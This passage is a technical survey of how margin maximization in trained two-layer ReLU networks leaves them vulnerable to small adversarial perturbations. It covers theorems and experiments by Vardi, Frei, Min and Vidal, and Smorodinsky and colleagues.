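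n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

A robust network exists for such data, with one hidden neuron per example. Each neuron's weights point toward its example, and a negative bias switches the neuron off for all the others. Near each example, the output depends on one neuron with small weights, so flipping the output's sign takes a perturbation of order √d. No classifier can be robust to perturbations of a larger order, since two inputs of length √d are at most 2√d apart.

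Training ends somewhere else. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can always reduce the logistic or exponential loss further by enlarging its weights, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can settle. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved where gradient flow takes this direction. It converges to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of the problem

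minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i,

where θ contains all the weights and biases and y_i is the label, +1 or −1. This is called margin maximization. The margin here is the smallest output on the training data relative to the size of the weights. In a linear classifier without a bias, a large margin in this sense also means a large distance from the data to the decision boundary. In a ReLU network it need not.

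An example from the paper shows the conflict. The inputs are the d coordinate directions multiplied by √d, half in each class. The table compares three networks at d = 3,072 that all output exactly +1 or −1 on the training data. The first two come from Vardi and colleagues, and the third merges the neurons of each class into one. The cost is the quantity that margin maximization minimizes, made as small as possible by rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's function.

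| Network | Hidden neurons | Cost | Perturbation that flips the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with negative biases | 3,072 | about 3,070 | at least 28 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 3,072 | 55 | about 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 2 | 1.4 | about 1 |

The robust network has by far the largest parameter norm, because it uses a separate neuron for every example and needs biases to keep the unwanted neurons safely below zero. In the other two networks, each input lies exactly where the neurons of the opposite class switch on, so a small step can activate all of them at once, or the single neuron that replaces them.

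The third network need not be exactly where training ends, but Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point has the same weakness. Their Theorem 4.1 gives a perturbation of length at most a constant times

√(d / (c²n)),

where c is the share of the smaller class, that flips the output for every training example. It points along the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and one subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones.

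The proof moves a positive example without increasing the sum received by any neuron with a positive output weight. The first part of the move brings every neuron with a negative output weight to the point of switching on, and the rest lowers the output from +1 to −1 or below.

If n is proportional to d and the dot products stay bounded, the perturbation has constant length, compared with √d for the robust network. For random inputs, the condition allows n of order √d/log d, which makes the perturbation of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. At d = 3,072, ignoring constants, that is a length of 7, compared with 55 for the robust network. However, the condition permits only about eight random examples at that dimension.

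In experiments, the effect extended well beyond this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs, with d between 100 and 1,000. The perturbation that flipped every example on the margin stayed far shorter than √d, and at least 92% of the examples lay within 10% of the smallest margin. Changing the network width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. The labels were random, so the networks could learn nothing that would apply to new data. The researchers also kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary training.

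### Why this is not left over from initialization

The theorem holds for any initial weights, as long as training fits the data. At a KKT point, every first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lacks the random part, left unchanged by training, that makes networks vulnerable on low-dimensional data. Shrinking the initial weights may affect which KKT point training approaches, but under the theorem's conditions the network is vulnerable at every such point.

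The direction of the attack also differs. In an untrained network, a perturbation that works on most inputs points along a combination of the random weights, so it changes with each draw of the weights. Here it depends only on the training data, and the same perturbation fools every network that training might converge to. If real networks trained from independent initial weights share adversarial perturbations, the random weights cannot fully explain their vulnerability. Vardi and colleagues point out that researchers have often observed such transfer between trained networks.

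The two mechanisms also scale differently. Relative to the length of the input, the perturbation is of order 1/√d in untrained networks, but in Theorem 4.1 it is of order 1/√n for balanced classes, whatever the input dimension. Copying pixels to enlarge an image adds coordinates but no examples, so margin maximization does not explain why vulnerability grew with image size on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

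### Clusters and new data

Theorem 4.1 applies only to the training examples and requires fewer of them than input coordinates. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) remove both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters. Each cluster has a single label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The training set may be much larger than d, but it needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster.

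They prove that the network at every KKT point then classifies new data accurately, but a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)) changes its classification of almost all new examples. Here c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand any perturbation up to length √d/8. Overfitting therefore cannot be the cause of the vulnerability. The trained network responds to all k cluster directions at every input, while the robust one responds only to the direction of the input's own cluster.

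If the clusters are tight, even the simple rule of copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust to perturbations of order √d. But gradient flow doesn't reach a robust solution, because one would require larger weights overall.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation one, they require about 1.4 million input coordinates even for two clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. Like Vardi and colleagues, Frei and colleagues cover only two-layer networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximization for other training algorithms, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.

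### Tiny initial weights and a different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, also used clustered data to test directly whether small initial weights are enough for robustness. They trained two-layer networks from weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. The data had 1,000 coordinates and ten clusters, six in one class and four in the other, with orthogonal centres of length one.

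The ReLU networks' neurons ended up pointing in just two directions, toward the average centre of each class, as in the one-neuron-per-class solution from the table. For the idealized version of this classifier, Min and Vidal prove that a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√k (0.32 for ten clusters) flips the output. So even near-zero initial weights did not make ReLU networks robust.

In the experiments, networks with a different activation function did learn all ten centres. For inputs of length one, the new function multiplies each neuron's ReLU output by a power of the cosine between its weights and the input. With the power 2, a neuron that points at the average of six orthogonal centres keeps only a sixth of its output on each of them, which favours neurons that point at a single centre. The idealized classifier withstands perturbations of size up to about 0.71, regardless of the number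 of clusters.

Min and Vidal trace the difference to an early phase when the weights are still tiny and change mainly in direction. A ReLU neuron turns towards the average of the examples that activate it, because each has equal influence. With the other activation, examples closer to the neuron's direction have more influence, so the neuron tends to align with one cluster.

In 2024 they could prove only parts of this account and supported the rest with experiments. In 2025 they proved that gradient flow finds robust networks of the second kind on clustered data, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

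The new activation also improved robustness on image features from a pretrained network and on MNIST, where networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones. The MNIST networks started from ordinary He weights, and their neurons did not learn individual digits, so their gain must have a somewhat different cause. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer preserves more of the differences between images.

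### When the limit is robust but training is slow

Smorodinsky and colleagues study a case in which margin maximization leads to the best possible boundary, and find that initialization still matters for a very long time. Their network has one input and two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂),

and has to give −1 a negative output and +1 a positive one. The best boundary is at zero. Once each neuron responds to only one of the two examples, the boundary lies at

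(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Each training step changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, and w₂ and b₂ by opposite amounts, so w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ stay constant. The numerator therefore approaches half the sum of those two values, which initialization fixes almost entirely, while the denominator grows as the logarithm of the number of steps t. So for almost every initialization that already fits both examples, the distance to the best boundary shrinks only as 1/ln t.

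With He initialization the biases start at zero, so a network that classifies both examples correctly begins with the best boundary, which is at zero. Unequal initial weights then push the boundary away, and it returns very slowly. Among 10,000 simulated networks, 2,368 learned the task. In about 10% of those, the numerator of the fraction that gives the boundary's position approaches a value of at least 1, so getting within 0.01 of the best boundary requires a denominator of about 100. At the step size in the simulations, that would take around 10⁴⁴ steps.

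Smaller initial weights would help this network, because the limit of the numerator is proportional to their size when the biases start at zero. If the initial weights were a tenth as large, the boundary would be about a tenth as far from its best position after the same long training.
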